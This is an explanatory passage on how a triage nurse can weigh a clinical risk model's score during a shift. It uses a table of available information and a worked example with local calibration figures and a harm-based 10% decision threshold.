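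### What the nurse could use during a shift

The triage nurse has only a few minutes for the 67-year-old woman with abdominal pain. The nurse could use several of these kinds of information in that time, but the hospital would have to prepare most of them.

| | What the nurse can do during a shift | What the hospital has to do first |
|---|---|---|
| Risk or confidence score | Treat it as a frequency among similar patients | Compare the scores with outcomes in its own patients |
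| Warning or abstention | Rely on her own assessment or ask a colleague | Set the limits, and count how often they apply |
| Accuracy by patient group | Read one line about patients like hers | Match stored scores with outcomes, and update the figures |
| Outcome feedback | Very little, since it arrives after the decision | Send regular summaries covering many patients |
| Her own first answer | Record a category before opening the score | Hide the score until she has done so |

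Suppose the nurse records the middle category, then opens the score and sees 31%, with a recommendation for a more urgent category. Her category differs from the model's, so she rechecks the pulse and blood pressure and finds no mistake in the entries. The software gives no warning that the patient is unlike those in its training data. The hospital reports below the score that, of the last 400 patients at this triage desk with scores between 25% and 35%, 112 (28%) needed intensive care within 24 hours.

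She still cannot tell whether this patient will need intensive care. But if undertriage does nine times as much harm as overtriage, the threshold for moving a patient up is a 10% risk. With 400 patients, the true rate could be a few points above or below 28%, but it would still be well above 10%, so she moves the patient up. If only 24 of the 400 (6%) had needed intensive care, the same score and explanation would have given her no good reason to change her mind.
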